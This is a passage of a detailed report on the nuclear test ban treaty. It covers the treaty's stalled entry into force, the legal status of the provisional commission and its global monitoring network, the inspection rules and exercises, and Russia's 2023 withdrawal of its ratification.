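# The nuclear test ban organization's provisional status and the politics of its monitoring data

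## The test ban treaty and the body that monitors it

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (the Treaty, or CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, by anyone, anywhere. It has 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but it has never entered into force because nine states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. In the meantime, a Preparatory Commission in Vienna, made up of the signatory states, has built a worldwide network of sensors to detect violations and runs it every day.

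The Treaty provides for a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which will not exist until the Treaty enters into force. Today there is only the Preparatory Commission for that organization (the Commission). It uses the initials CTBTO on its website and in its publications, so a document with "CTBTO" on the cover comes from the Commission or its staff.

### What the Treaty bans

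Article I of the treaty bans parties from setting off a nuclear explosion for any purpose, including civilian ones. Parties must also prevent such explosions anywhere under their jurisdiction or control, and may not cause or encourage them elsewhere. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) confirms that the ban covers all environments and explosions of any size. This went well beyond the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which outlawed tests above ground, under water and in space, but the nuclear powers kept testing underground.

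The Treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who heads the US advocacy group, says that the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) all take the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. On that reading, weapons laboratories may still simulate explosions on computers and run "subcritical" experiments, which stop short of a chain reaction. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) lists this allowance among the main complaints about the draft in 1996. Critics feared that states with advanced laboratories would keep improving their weapons without testing. Supporters answered that even an imperfect ban would create a legal norm with which to stigmatise testing.

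### Deadlock in Geneva, adoption in New York

The Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva, negotiated the treaty text. It decides by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. Talks began in January 1994. Two years later the draft still had 1,200 brackets around disputed language, concepts and punctuation, according to the Acronym Institute, which chronicled the negotiations. The Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, produced a final draft by the summer. *Chairman of Negotiating Group Regrets Lack of Consensus on Draft CTBT* (United Nations, 1996) records his report of 19 August that there was no consensus on the draft, although many delegations could accept it as it stood.

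India was the main obstacle. *History of the Treaty*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives India's two main objections. The draft did not commit the nuclear-weapon states to eliminating their arsenals within a fixed time, and it could enter into force only if particular states, including India, ratified it. India considered this ratification rule unprecedented and contrary to customary international law. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* recounts that India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, declared that India would not sign, "not now, not ever," while that rule stood. India had offered alternatives, citing the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention as a model.

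India also refused to let the Conference send the text on to the UN General Assembly, so the Treaty's supporters bypassed the Conference. Belgium adopted the draft as a national text, and Australia took it to the Assembly, where no single state has a veto. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly voted 158 to 3 in favour, with 5 abstentions, according to its official record, *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996). India, Bhutan and Libya voted against. The Treaty opened for signature on 24 September, and 71 states signed that day.

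Adopting the Treaty in New York bypassed India's veto but left in place the clause to which India had objected. Under that clause, India or any of 43 other states could still keep the Treaty from taking effect.

### The 44 states and the nine still missing

Under Article XIV, the Treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. The negotiators listed the states that had formally taken part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament and appeared in either of two International Atomic Energy Agency inventories, one of nuclear power reactors (April 1996) and the other of research reactors (December 1995). The list therefore includes both the established nuclear powers and countries such as Bangladesh, Peru and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), any of which can delay entry into force by not ratifying.

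Thirty-five of the 44 have ratified. A fact sheet of July 2026 from the CTBTO (2026) names the nine that the Treaty still needs:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in effect. Russia had one until it withdrew it in 2023.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed.

A state joins the Commission by signing the treaty, even if it has not ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, so they are members and have a say in how the monitoring network develops. India, North Korea and Pakistan are not members because they have not signed.

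The Treaty provides no way to bypass a listed state that has not ratified it. States can amend the Treaty only after it has entered into force, so they cannot use the amendment procedure to shorten the list. Since 1999, the states that have ratified have held a conference every two years to look for ways to speed up entry into force. They can urge the nine remaining states to ratify, but they cannot waive the requirement.

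Ratifications by states outside Annex 2 do not bring the Treaty closer to entry into force. In August 2025 the Treaty had 187 signatures and 178 ratifications. Tonga has since signed the Treaty and ratified it on 7 July 2026, bringing the totals to 188 and 179, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a repost of the Commission's statement. Only China and North Korea have yet to ratify in the Commission's regional group for South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East. But Tonga is not an Annex 2 state, so nine required ratifications are still missing.

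### The Commission and its Secretariat

The states that had signed the Treaty (the States Signatories) set up the Commission by a resolution of 19 November 1996. They reasoned that a monitoring system on this scale would take years to build and had to be ready when the Treaty entered into force. The CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission* lists two tasks for the Commission: promoting signature and ratification, and building up the means to verify compliance, which includes running the monitoring system provisionally.

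The Commission has a plenary, in which all States Signatories sit, and two working groups that make recommendations to it. Mayhew and Höfter's *Navigating the CTBTO* describes how the two groups differ in practice. Working Group A handles the budget and administration. Its sessions last two or three days, and most attendees are diplomats already posted to Vienna. Working Group B handles verification. Its sessions last about ten days, and governments send large delegations of technical experts from home. Each group usually meets twice a year, and all three bodies aim to decide by consensus. A smaller Advisory Group of experts advises on finance.

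The Provisional Technical Secretariat (the Secretariat), an international staff of nearly 300, does the daily work. It opened its offices in Vienna on 17 March 1997. Its head, the Executive Secretary, is Robert Floyd of Australia. The annual budget is about $130 million, and roughly four-fifths of it goes to verification.

### The monitoring network

The main item in that spending is the International Monitoring System (IMS), a network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories whose sites the Treaty specifies. It combines four technologies. Seismic stations record shock waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record sound waves in the air that are too low for humans to hear. All three can detect and locate a burst of energy. Because earthquakes and large chemical explosions also release energy, a fourth type of station samples the air for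 radionuclides, the radioactive particles and gases that a nuclear explosion can leave behind. The laboratories analyse samples from these stations.

The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the network as of 31 December 2025. "Certified" means a station meets the Commission's technical specifications and counts as an operating part of the system.

| Type of facility | Planned | Certified |
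|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | 73 |
| **All stations** | **321** | **293** |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | 14 |
| **All facilities** | **337** | **307** |

The total was still 307 in July 2026. Growth has slowed, with the Secretariat certifying only one new station in 2025, an infrasound station in China. Of the 28 stations still without certification, eight are complete, two are under construction, and five are in contract talks. Work has not begun on the other 13.

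Certified stations do not always deliver data. In 2024, data availability averaged about 88 percent for the primary seismic network and 84 percent for the auxiliary one, compared with nearly 98 percent for infrasound. Much of the equipment is old, and the Secretariat carried out or completed 62 replacement and renovation projects in 2025.

### From a sensor to a national data centre

Suppose an explosion goes off deep underground. The shock wave travels through the rock and reaches seismometers at several primary stations within minutes. These stations send data to Vienna continuously, either directly or through a data centre in the host country. The data travel over the Global Communications Infrastructure, a closed network of satellite, cellular, internet and land links, and are authenticated to guard against tampering.

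The data reach the International Data Centre (IDC), part of the Secretariat in Vienna, almost in real time. Software there detects signals and works out which ones, recorded at different stations, come from the same event. In 2025 Working Group B agreed to use a newer program for this step, NET-VISA, which uses Bayesian statistics to weigh the evidence from the whole network at once. The IDC can also request data from the auxiliary seismic stations to refine the results. Human analysts then review and correct the automatic results to produce a list of events, the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

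Because such a bulletin contains many earthquakes, the Treaty's Protocol also provides for a screened bulletin. The IDC applies standard criteria to each event and scores how well it fits a natural or non-nuclear man-made cause. It can then screen out the events that fit well.

Evidence that an explosion was nuclear has to come from the radionuclide stations, and it may come later or not at all. Radioactive gas must first escape from the ground, and the wind must carry it to a station. The IDC models the movement of air masses to connect a detection with a possible source. Errors are still possible because the atmosphere always contains radioactive xenon from other sources, at levels that vary widely. The Secretariat has spent years measuring this background, with money from the European Union and Japan, so that it can recognise unusual samples.

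Within hours of a suspected nuclear explosion, States Signatories receive its location, time, depth and magnitude from Vienna, and further analysis follows. Each state can set up a national data centre to receive both the raw data and the IDC's products. The network carried an average of 36 gigabytes a day in 2025. The Secretariat supplies software that lets the centres' analysts check the IDC's work and combine its data with recordings from their own stations. Governments are responsible for judging what the event was and whether anyone broke the ban.

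### The North Korean tests and the missing inspectors

North Korea's six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 have been the clearest trials of the network, which detected all of them. No other country has carried out a nuclear test this century. North Korea has not signed the Treaty, so its tests did not violate it. The detections still gave governments a common set of measurements while the Treaty had no legal force.

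The record is limited as evidence because North Korea announced its tests, so nobody had to prove that a government was lying. It would be much harder to prove that a state had set off a very small explosion if it denied doing so. Kimball, a firm supporter of the Treaty, accepts that such an explosion could escape detection or leave a signal that the network cannot confidently distinguish from an earthquake or a chemical blast. The United States now accuses China of conducting such a test in June 2020.

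The Treaty provides for on-site inspection, in which a team searches the ground where a suspected explosion took place. States can request an inspection only after the Treaty enters into force. Until then, the Commission can prepare for inspections but has no right to send a team to a real suspected site. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a large inspection exercise in Namibia, the first on this scale since 2014, which Floyd discussed in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). The Commission has spent about three billion dollars since 1997 preparing for the Treaty's entry into force, which may never happen, and governments already rely on its measurements. This raises the question of how the Commission can keep its authority while the treaty that should give it its powers is not in force.

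## What "provisional" means in law, and which powers it withholds

Because the Treaty is not in force, the Commission draws its powers from a resolution that the States Signatories adopted in New York on 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the Treaty opened for signature. CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) has 22 paragraphs and an appendix of suggested tasks. The signatories expected this arrangement to last only a few years. Much of what now looks odd about the Commission, including its open-ended life and its inability to carry out inspections, follows from wording that would hardly have mattered if the arrangement had been that brief.

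### The resolution of 19 November 1996

Paragraph 1 requires the Commission to prepare for the Treaty's implementation and for the first session of the Conference of the States Parties, the assembly in which every state bound by the Treaty will have a vote. The Conference cannot meet before the Treaty enters into force.

Paragraph 4 makes signature the only condition of membership, so Russia kept its seat when it withdrew its ratification in 2023. The resolution contains no procedure for expelling a member. Signature also creates some duties under general treaty law, separate from membership.

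Paragraph 7 gives the Commission standing as an international organization, with authority to make agreements and whatever other legal capacity its work requires. Bauer and O'Reilly, who both worked for the Commission when they published a legal study of it in 2016, explain that international law treats it as a separate organization from the future CTBTO. The Commission can therefore own equipment, employ staff and sign agreements in its own name. By 2008 it had cooperation agreements with the United Nations, the UN Development Programme and the World Meteorological Organization, according to *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (Aust, Asada and colleagues, 2008), a study from the Dutch institute Clingendael. The UN's Juridical Yearbook for 2012 contains a 17-page legal opinion on the status of the resolution itself.

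The monitoring network depends on paragraph 14, which puts the Commission in charge of developing and testing the International Monitoring System and the International Data Centre, and of their "provisional operation as necessary" until they are formally commissioned. Paragraph 5(c) lets the Commission spend its members' contributions on this work.

Paragraph 15, which deals with on-site inspections, contains no such phrase. It allows the Commission to draft a manual, buy and test equipment, and train inspectors, all to support inspections "from the entry into force of the Treaty". So the signatories allowed the Commission to run the sensors before the treaty enters into force, but not to carry out inspections.

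### A lifespan with no end date

Under paragraph 20, the Commission transfers its rights, assets, obligations and functions to the CTBTO at the first session of the Conference. Under paragraph 21, the Commission exists until that session ends. The resolution sets no deadline for the session. It also has no expiry clause and does not require a review after ten years or a decision by the members on whether to carry on.

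The Treaty would enter into force 180 days after the last of the 44 listed states ratified it. The treaty text that the CTBTO publishes requires the UN Secretary-General, as depositary, to convene the Conference within another 30 days. The Commission would cease to exist about seven months after the final ratification, plus the length of the session. Neither text sets a deadline for that ratification.

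The signatories saw little need for a closing date. According to Bauer and O'Reilly, they thought entry into force would take only a few years. Bauer and O'Reilly quote Weston, who recalled in 2012 that he, and he thought most others in the Geneva talks, had assumed that all the nuclear-weapon states would ratify and then press the rest to follow. The resolution turned 30 in November 2026, and the event in paragraph 21 is no nearer than it was in 2008.

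The resolution sets no end date, so the Commission continues unless its members act to end it. This has probably helped it survive. If the resolution had run for ten years, the members would have had to renew it, and since they try to decide everything by consensus, a dissatisfied government could have demanded something in return at each renewal.

### Provisional operation and provisional application

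"Provisional operation" means only that the Commission runs the network of monitoring stations and the data centre before the Conference has formally commissioned them. The term covers equipment, staff and money, and it places no treaty obligation on any state.

In treaty law, "provisional application" means that states agree to be bound by all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. Article 25 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states have agreed to it in some other way. The test ban treaty has no such clause, and its negotiating states have not since agreed to apply it provisionally.

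Suppose a signatory switches off a seismic station on its territory. If the Treaty applied provisionally, the state would be breaking a legal duty to supply data. Under the current provisional operation, the Secretariat can telephone, offer a technician, or cite any agreement it has with that state, but it cannot accuse the state of violating the Treaty.

Aust and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, signatories arguably already apply a substantial part of the Treaty provisionally, because they have let the Commission build and run most of the verification system. But they add that, formally, nobody can use the network to verify the Treaty until it enters into force. Governments draw conclusions from the bulletins they receive, but those conclusions have no standing under the Treaty, however good the data are.

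The words "as necessary" in paragraph 14 let the Commission judge how much operation is enough, so its members can disagree about it. Aust and colleagues reported in 2008 that the Commission lacked the money to run the data centre around the clock and that some members did not want it to. China was among the states unwilling to let others have all the network's advantages without committing themselves to the Treaty. A government can coherently hold that full service is part of what states get for ratifying, and that anything more than testing the system is not yet "necessary". In its August 2025 background paper, the CTBTO still described the data centre as working in a provisional mode.

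The signatories allowed some early operation because Article IV of the Treaty requires the verification system to work on the day of entry into force, and the only way to learn whether hundreds of stations work together is to run them. Aust and colleagues call the Commission's resulting powers "rather unique" for a preparatory body.

### Two other provisional bodies

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the best-known case of a treaty that stayed provisional. Governments negotiated its tariff cuts and trade rules in 1947 and planned an International Trade Organization to administer them. The first governments began applying the GATT on 1 January 1948, under a protocol of provisional application. The US Congress never approved the organization's charter, the Truman administration gave up on it in 1950, and the organization never came into being. The GATT continued until the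 World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Even its secretariat in Geneva formally belonged to an interim commission that governments had created in 1948 to prepare for the International Trade Organization.

Aust and colleagues cite the GATT as proof that provisional application can work for decades, though governments had to follow many of its trade rules only as far as their existing legislation allowed, and could leave at 60 days' notice. The rules still bound them, and each government could withdraw its own tariff cuts from a partner that cheated. The test ban, by contrast, has a well-equipped organization, but the obligations it is supposed to verify are not in force. The GATT is therefore a better precedent for putting the ban itself into effect early than for what the Commission does now.

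The Chemical Weapons Convention followed a course closer to the one the signatories of 1996 seem to have expected for the test ban treaty. It opened for signature in January 1993, and a preparatory commission in The Hague spent the next four years writing procedures and recruiting and training inspectors. The convention was to enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996. The convention took effect on 29 April 1997, its first conference met in May, and the preparatory commission dissolved.

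The two commissions had similar mandates, but their treaties had different rules for entry into force. By mid-2008, 144 states had ratified the test ban, more than twice the number the chemical convention had needed. Under the chemical convention's rule, India, which cited that convention as a model during the Geneva talks, could have stayed out without preventing the test ban from taking effect for other states.

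A looser rule also changes a reluctant state's incentives. The United States ratified the chemical convention four days before it took effect, and Russia followed later that year. Both knew that the new organization would start work, elect its governing council and hire its inspectors with or without them. No state on the test ban's list of 44 faces such a deadline. As long as one of them stays out, the permanent organization cannot start work, so that state loses no seat on its governing council by waiting.

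The stricter rule was still defensible, because a test ban in force without the United States, China, India and Pakistan would have left out most of the states most likely to test. The negotiators chose to require ratification by every state they considered essential, which left no way to bring the treaty into force with fewer.

### What exists now and what waits

Five powers in the Treaty depend on entry into force. The Commission has made preparations for some of them.

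| Power | What exists now | What waits for entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | A draft manual, equipment, about 240 surrogate inspectors, field exercises | A party's right to request an inspection, and the inspected state's duty to allow one that the Executive Council approves |
| Formal consultation and clarification | Ordinary diplomacy, with no deadline for an answer | A duty to answer another party's questions within 48 hours |
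| Executive Council | No equivalent; the Commission's plenary does not have these powers | A body of 51 elected states that approves inspections and takes up disputes about compliance |
| Binding duty to supply data | Voluntary supply, and agreements with some host states | A duty on every party to provide data from its stations in the network |
| Referral of violations | Any government may go to the United Nations on its own account | The Conference, or the Council in urgent cases, may take a case to the United Nations with its own conclusions |

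The most important missing body is the Executive Council, because inspections and much of the clarification procedure go through it. The Conference would elect its members from six regions. Most of the Council's substantive decisions would need 34 votes, two-thirds of all members, while an inspection would need 30. The Commission cannot replace the Council with its own plenary, because the resolution gives the plenary no power over any state's compliance.

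Formal clarification would let a worried government demand an explanation without accusing anyone of a violation. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) describes three routes. The government could question the other state directly. It could ask the Director-General, who would head the permanent secretariat, for relevant information the secretariat holds. Or it could go through the Executive Council, which would have to forward the question, obtain the reply and pass it back, all within 96 hours. A government that found the reply inadequate could ask again, and then call for a special meeting of the Council.

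Today a government can put the same questions through an embassy, and the other side may ignore them. The formal version might not always be better. Chalmers and Wingo looked at similar procedures under the chemical and biological weapons conventions, including exchanges over the poisoning of Alexei Navalny and an outbreak of crop-eating insects in Cuba. They conclude that formal requests create a public forum, which governments can misuse unless they have agreed beforehand how it should work. They also find that this part of the Treaty has received far less attention than the sensors or the inspections, although the 1996 resolution listed it among the procedures the Commission might need to write.

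If a party ignored a demand to correct its behaviour, the Conference could suspend its rights under the Treaty. If a violation threatened the Treaty's purpose, the Conference could recommend collective measures. The organization could not impose either step by force, and serious cases would go to the UN Security Council.

The Security Council can already act without the Treaty, and it passed a series of resolutions against North Korea, which announced its tests. Aust and colleagues argue that the Council would find it much harder to agree on sanctions if a tremor were ambiguous and the suspected state denied testing, because it would need convincing evidence and might be unable to get it without an inspection.

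### How an inspection would work

If the Treaty were in force, any party could send an inspection request to the Executive Council and the Director-General. The treaty text on the CTBTO's website allows the request to use data from the monitoring network, information from the requesting state's own satellites and sensors (its "national technical means"), or both. The Director-General would have to pass the request to the accused state within six hours. That state would have 72 hours from the Director-General's request for clarification to explain itself. The Council would then vote on the request. Both states could join the debate but not vote.

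If 30 members approved, the inspected state would get at least 24 hours' notice of the team's arrival. The inspectors would begin with the least intrusive methods. They would send the Council a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection would continue unless a majority of the Council voted within 72 hours to stop it. Drilling for underground samples would need a separate majority vote. An inspection could last 60 days, and the Council could add up to 70 more.

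The inspected state may shield military secrets unrelated to the inspection, but may not use this right to hide a violation. If the Council found that a government had abused the right to request inspections, it could suspend that government's right to request more or to sit on the Council.

The procedure begins with a vote of the Executive Council, so no part of it can happen now. It is meant for cases like the American allegation about June 2020.

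### Exercises in Jordan and Namibia

The Commission has rehearsed inspections on a large scale three times, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026. Oleson's *On-site inspections* (2015) shows the volunteer inspectors in Jordan, who worked from a base of portable laboratories. Their tasks included measuring how well the ground conducts electricity, which can help reveal disturbed rock or buried objects.

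The next exercise was planned for Sri Lanka in 2025, but Sri Lanka withdrew as host that February, and in May the Commission approved negotiations with Namibia. According to the CTBTO's background paper, a 2024 preparatory exercise in the mountains of Hungary had produced a long list of lessons about logistics, communications and safety. The Secretariat was also still working on gaps in drilling, seismic surveys and the measurement of argon-37, a radioactive gas that forms when neutrons from an underground explosion strike calcium in the rock.

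The Commission scheduled the Namibian exercise for 10 October to 20 November 2026. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that the organisers brought in about 150 tonnes of equipment by sea and air and planned a temporary base in Swakopmund. The participants included outside evaluators and surrogate inspectors, who are experts nominated by signatory states to act as inspectors. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reports that by mid-October teams were searching about 900 square kilometres of the Erongo region for sites that the organisers had planted. The organisers had wanted a difficult search, and Summers and Bramnik, in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)*, planned for an area close to the 1,000 square kilometres that the Treaty allows.

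No evaluation of the exercise seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so it is not yet clear whether the teams found the planted sites, or how quickly. Good results would be valuable. Floyd argues on the CTBTO's page about the exercise that the network can detect an explosion but that final confirmation has to come from inspectors on the ground. An inspectorate that had never practised would be of little use on the day the treaty entered into force.

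Namibia had invited the inspectors, whereas a government with something to hide would argue over access, restrict the team's movements on national security grounds and stall while radioactive traces decayed. Organisers can write such obstruction into an exercise scenario, but they cannot rehearse the vote in which 30 governments would have to decide whether to send inspectors to China, Russia or the United States.

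### Proposals to end the limbo

Supporters of the Treaty have looked for ways to obtain some of these powers without waiting for all 44 ratifications. One idea is for willing states to start applying the Treaty provisionally. They would show that the ban works and that inspectors can verify it, which might persuade some of the remaining states to ratify. A treaty can be applied provisionally for a very long time, as the GATT was.

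The Treaty has no clause for provisional application, so the negotiating states would have to agree to it in another way, perhaps at a special conference. Bauer and O'Reilly note the problems of finding the right forum and including all the negotiating states. Including them all would be hard because India took part in the negotiations and then voted against the text.

Ownership is another obstacle, and perhaps a worse one. The data centre and other existing assets belong to the Commission, whose members include the United States and China. Aust and colleagues consider it unlikely that states such as these, which have not ratified the Treaty, would let a smaller group take over a system they help to pay for. If they did agree to a transfer, they might stop paying or stop supplying data from stations on their territory. Aust and colleagues conclude that applying more of the Treaty provisionally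 would be complicated and bring no real benefit. They recommend more modest measures, such as paying dues in full and on time, finishing the remaining stations, and creating a voluntary fund to run the data centre day and night. Supporters could not simply hand the network to the International Atomic Energy Agency either, because, as Bauer and O'Reilly point out, the agency has neither a mandate nor the expertise to monitor and inspect for nuclear explosions.

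States cannot take the seemingly simpler step of changing the rule for entry into force, because they cannot amend the Treaty until it is in force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) describes the rule as "a very high bar", and the lawyer Lenefsky called it "an example of bad international lawyering" in the title of a 1999 article. The ratifying states could in principle write a new agreement that put the ban into effect among themselves, but they would face the same problem with the Commission's assets. The agreement would also bind very few of the states that matter most, since six of the nine missing states have openly tested nuclear weapons, and Britain and France would be the only nuclear-armed members. Most of the other ratifying states gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which already binds them not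 to test.

Under a third approach, signatories could agree to invite inspections before the treaty enters into force, leaving the legal position unchanged. Aust and colleagues object that the Commission has no power to carry out inspections, so the volunteers would need to build a costly parallel organization. They also doubt that Russia would volunteer while the United States and China stayed out.

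More modest proposals would not need inspectors from Vienna. In his speech for the Arms Control Association, Kimball recalls that in 2005 his organization and other experts proposed confidence-building measures at the nuclear powers' test sites, which some states dismissed as premature. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, suggested that the United States, Russia and China observe one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. Chalmers and Wingo also favour voluntary declarations and visits, arguing that governments find it easier to build confidence quietly than to settle an accusation in public.

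These visits could help with the hardest technical problem, which is telling a permitted experiment from a forbidden explosion too small for the network to detect. But the host decides what to show and when, so observers learn nothing about experiments they aren't invited to, and a visit years after a suspicious event may find little. Even so, this is the only proposal that three governments could carry out without asking the other 185 signatories.

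The Treaty itself provides the remaining method, a conference of ratifying states every two years under Article XIV. These conferences decide by consensus, and only on measures "consistent with international law". The 14th took place in New York in September 2025. States that have signed but not ratified may attend as observers, so the governments that most need persuading can listen without agreeing to anything. The conferences issue declarations and appoint coordinators to encourage ratification between meetings.

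The objection to these conferences is that they have brought no net increase in the number of required ratifications since mid-2008. Then, as in December 2026, 35 of the 44 required states had ratified. Indonesia ratified in the interim, but Russia withdrew its ratification. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the conferences, observed that Russia's withdrawal had raised the number of missing ratifications from eight to nine since the previous conference.

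## Signature without ratification: Russia's 2023 decision

Russia is the first state to withdraw its ratification of the Treaty, which has no procedure for doing so. How much the decision matters depends on what obligations a state has toward a treaty it has signed but not ratified, and lawyers still disagree about that.

### What a signature commits a state to

A government that signs a treaty approves the text and signals that it may join. It consents to carry the treaty out only when it ratifies, by depositing a formal document with the depositary, which for the test ban treaty is the UN Secretary-General. Domestic law usually requires parliament's approval first. In Russia both chambers pass a federal law, and in the United States two-thirds of the senators voting must agree. Ratification brings full obligations once a treaty takes effect. The test ban treaty has not taken effect, so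 even the 179 states that have ratified it have no duty yet under Article I, which contains the ban.

States that have signed or ratified a treaty are not bound by its terms until it enters into force, but Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires them to refrain from acts that would defeat its "object and purpose" before then. Koplow (2023) explains in *Russia, the CTBT, and International Law* that a state that has only signed has this duty until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party, while a state that has also ratified has it until the treaty takes effect, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed".

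A signatory can free itself from the obligations that come with signing by telling the depositary that it will not join the treaty. The United States did this with the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, and with the Arms Trade Treaty. People often call this "unsigning", although the signature stays on record. A state that withdraws its ratification takes back only its consent to carry out the treaty. Both steps differ from leaving a treaty that is in force. Article IX of the test ban treaty lets a party leave to protect its supreme national interests, but, as Koplow notes, no state can use that article yet.

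The phrase "object and purpose" is vague, and Gragl and Fitzmaurice, in *Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention*, count the article among the most opaque in the convention. The five nuclear powers of the Non-Proliferation Treaty removed some of the doubt on 15 September 2016, when they jointly declared that any nuclear explosion would defeat the test ban treaty's object and purpose (EU Non-Proliferation Consortium, 2018). The UN Security Council recognised the declaration in Resolution 2310 later that month. *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (Arms Control Association, 2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, notes that 42 states, including Israel, co-sponsored the resolution, and concludes that every signatory already has a legal obligation not to test.

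Most specialists agree with them, but Carlson (2019) cautions that this reading of Article 18 is "not universally accepted". He also considers it disputable whether the ban has become customary law, which would apply even to states that haven't signed the treaty. That question matters most for India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have no duty under Article 18 because they never signed.

The 2016 declaration covers what the duty forbids but not how long it lasts. After thirty years, a ratifying state could plausibly argue that the delay in the treaty's entry into force has become undue and that its duty has lapsed, and Koplow accepts that a state could perhaps do this in principle. A state that has only signed cannot use this argument, because the delay condition appears only in the rule for ratifying states. Read literally, Article 18 now gives Britain and France, which have ratified, an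 excuse that the United States and China do not have.

In practice a signatory can leave more easily, since it need only declare that it will not join. The United States came close to doing this in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of official nuclear policy, which ruled out seeking ratification but promised continued support for the Commission. Washington has never told the depositary that it will not join the Treaty, so other governments still treat it as a signatory with the duties of one.

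### Four weeks in October 2023

Russia signed the Treaty on the day it opened for signature and ratified it in June 2000, eight months after the US Senate had rejected it. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would test a nuclear weapon only if the United States did so first.

On 5 October 2023, Putin spoke at the Valdai Discussion Club's annual conference in Sochi. Kuramitsu (2023) reports in *Russia 'Deratifies' Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that he declined to say "whether we really need or don't need to conduct tests". He complained that the United States had signed the Treaty without ratifying it, and suggested that Russia could respond in kind. According to ICAN's *Russia revokes ratification of nuclear test ban treaty*, he left the decision to the deputies of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament.

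The next day the Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, said the chamber would discuss the matter, and he soon reported support from every faction, according to Meduza's *Russian State Duma passes bill to withdraw ratification* (2023). Volodin called the plan a "mirror response" to the United States. DW's *Russia's Duma votes to revoke nuclear test ban treaty* (2023) reports that the bill passed its first reading unanimously on 17 October. The second and third readings followed on 18 October, and VOA (2023) gives both votes as 415 to 0. The Federation Council, the upper house, approved the bill 156 to 0 on 25 October. Putin signed it on 2 November, four weeks after his speech.

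ICAN reports that the 2023 law repealed only the first article of the law by which Russia had ratified the Treaty in 2000, and left the provisions on cooperation with the monitoring system in place. Lieber Institute's *An Assessment of Russia's Withdrawal from the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2024), by the US Air Force lawyer Ted Richard, quotes the official explanation that the United States had taken "the most destructive approach" of all the states that had not ratified, which had created an imbalance between the two countries' obligations. TASS's *CTBT deratification puts Russia on par with US* (2023) reports that Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the international organizations in Vienna, wrote on the day of signing that the law put Russia "on an equal footing with the United States".

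Russian officials also said repeatedly that they were not clearing the way for a test. Vladimir Yermakov, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said on 16 October that withdrawing ratification did not mean Russia intended to resume testing. Leonid Slutsky, chair of the Duma's foreign affairs committee, said that Russia would keep to its obligations under the Treaty and to the ban itself. On 10 October, however, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov had accused the United States of making preparations at its Nevada test site, which the US State Department denied.

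Hours after a Duma vote on the bill, the United States set off a large chemical explosive underground in Nevada. Richard stresses that the explosion was not nuclear and complied with the Treaty. The blast was meant to help scientists recognise small nuclear tests elsewhere. Even so, work at a former test site can easily feed suspicion when no outsider has a right to inspect it. Satellite images showed new construction at the American, Russian and Chinese sites in 2023.

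### The Secretariat's response

The Commission's Executive Secretary, Robert Floyd, had no power to stop Russia. Before the votes, he praised Russia in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* as a consistent supporter of the Treaty since the negotiations. He noted that it hosts the second-largest share of the monitoring network, which he put at 32 stations, and credited Russian officials with bringing that share close to completion. He wrote that it would be "concerning and deeply unfortunate" if any signatory reconsidered its ratification.

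After the Duma's final vote, Floyd used stronger words in a second *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2023), dated 18 October, calling the decision "very disappointing and deeply regrettable". He said Russia had told the Commission that it was not leaving the Treaty, would keep all its stations running and share their data, and would remain a member with the same rights and obligations as any other signatory.

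Repeating these assurances in public was probably the most useful thing Floyd could do. Moscow had now made a promise about the stations to the whole membership, and any later interruption would count as breaking it. He also avoided giving Russia a reason to treat the Secretariat as an opponent, since such hostility could have put the data at risk.

### What Russia kept and what it gave up

Membership in the Commission depends only on signing the treaty, so Russia kept its seat, its vote and its access to the monitoring data, and still had to pay dues. The table compares Russia's position before and after the law with that of the United States.

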